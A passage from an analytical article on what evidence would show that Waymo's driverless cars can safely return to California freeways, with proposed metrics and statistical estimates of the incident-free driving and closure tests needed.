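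- Hard braking would provide evidence about switching. An event counts if the car loses at least 3 m/s while braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Gentle braking at 2.5 m/s² would never count. The requirement covers testing but not commercial service.
- Crashes, police notices of traffic violations and total miles would provide evidence about risk.

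The list does not include how often the fallback takes over. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on the crash rate per use, even if they know about every crash. The list also has no data that would show whether the policy and the planner fail together.

### California's conditions for a return to freeways

The DMV's order of November 11 is the most concrete current demand for evidence. Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the company says they can drive. According to MyNewsLA, the department will review the corrective measures and keep the restriction in place if it still finds deficiencies. Potter reports that the department has given no timeline.

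"Detect and respond" corresponds closely to the detection and action claims. The word "safely" brings in the risk claim, but the published conditions give no number for it. They also don't mention switching or independence, which may be reasonable because the department regulates how the cars behave and Waymo has not said that it uses a separate fallback planner. The department should also ask about false alarms, because a car that passed by braking at every orange cone would be a new hazard on a freeway.

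The earlier incidents give a rough idea of how much driving would be convincing. There were eight in the 37 days up to November 6, or about one every four and a half days. If incidents were independent and the fleet returned with the same amount of freeway driving, it would have only a 5% chance of going 14 days without one at the old rate, so doing that would be fairly good evidence of some improvement. Equally strong evidence of a tenfold improvement would take about 139 days without an incident.

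Waymo cannot collect that evidence with driverless cars in California during the ban. According to Sataua, it is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. If these cars drove a twentieth as much as the driverless fleet did, the two weeks would become nine months, and the 139 days would become more than seven years. The specialists would also intervene before some of the entries, so engineers would have to simulate what the car would have done.

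Waymo can speed this up by deliberately sending test cars past closures, since road agencies plan most of them in advance. If the cars passed 3,000 varied closures without entering any, the upper bound on the entry rate would be 0.1% per closure. The department would then have to decide whether that is low enough, given how many closures the whole fleet passes. A fleet that passed 1,000 a week could still enter one a week on average.

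The company could also ask to return under narrower conditions, for example only on freeways where the road agency sends it live closure data. The cars would then have to recognize fewer closures by themselves, so the same rate of mistakes would put fewer workers in danger.
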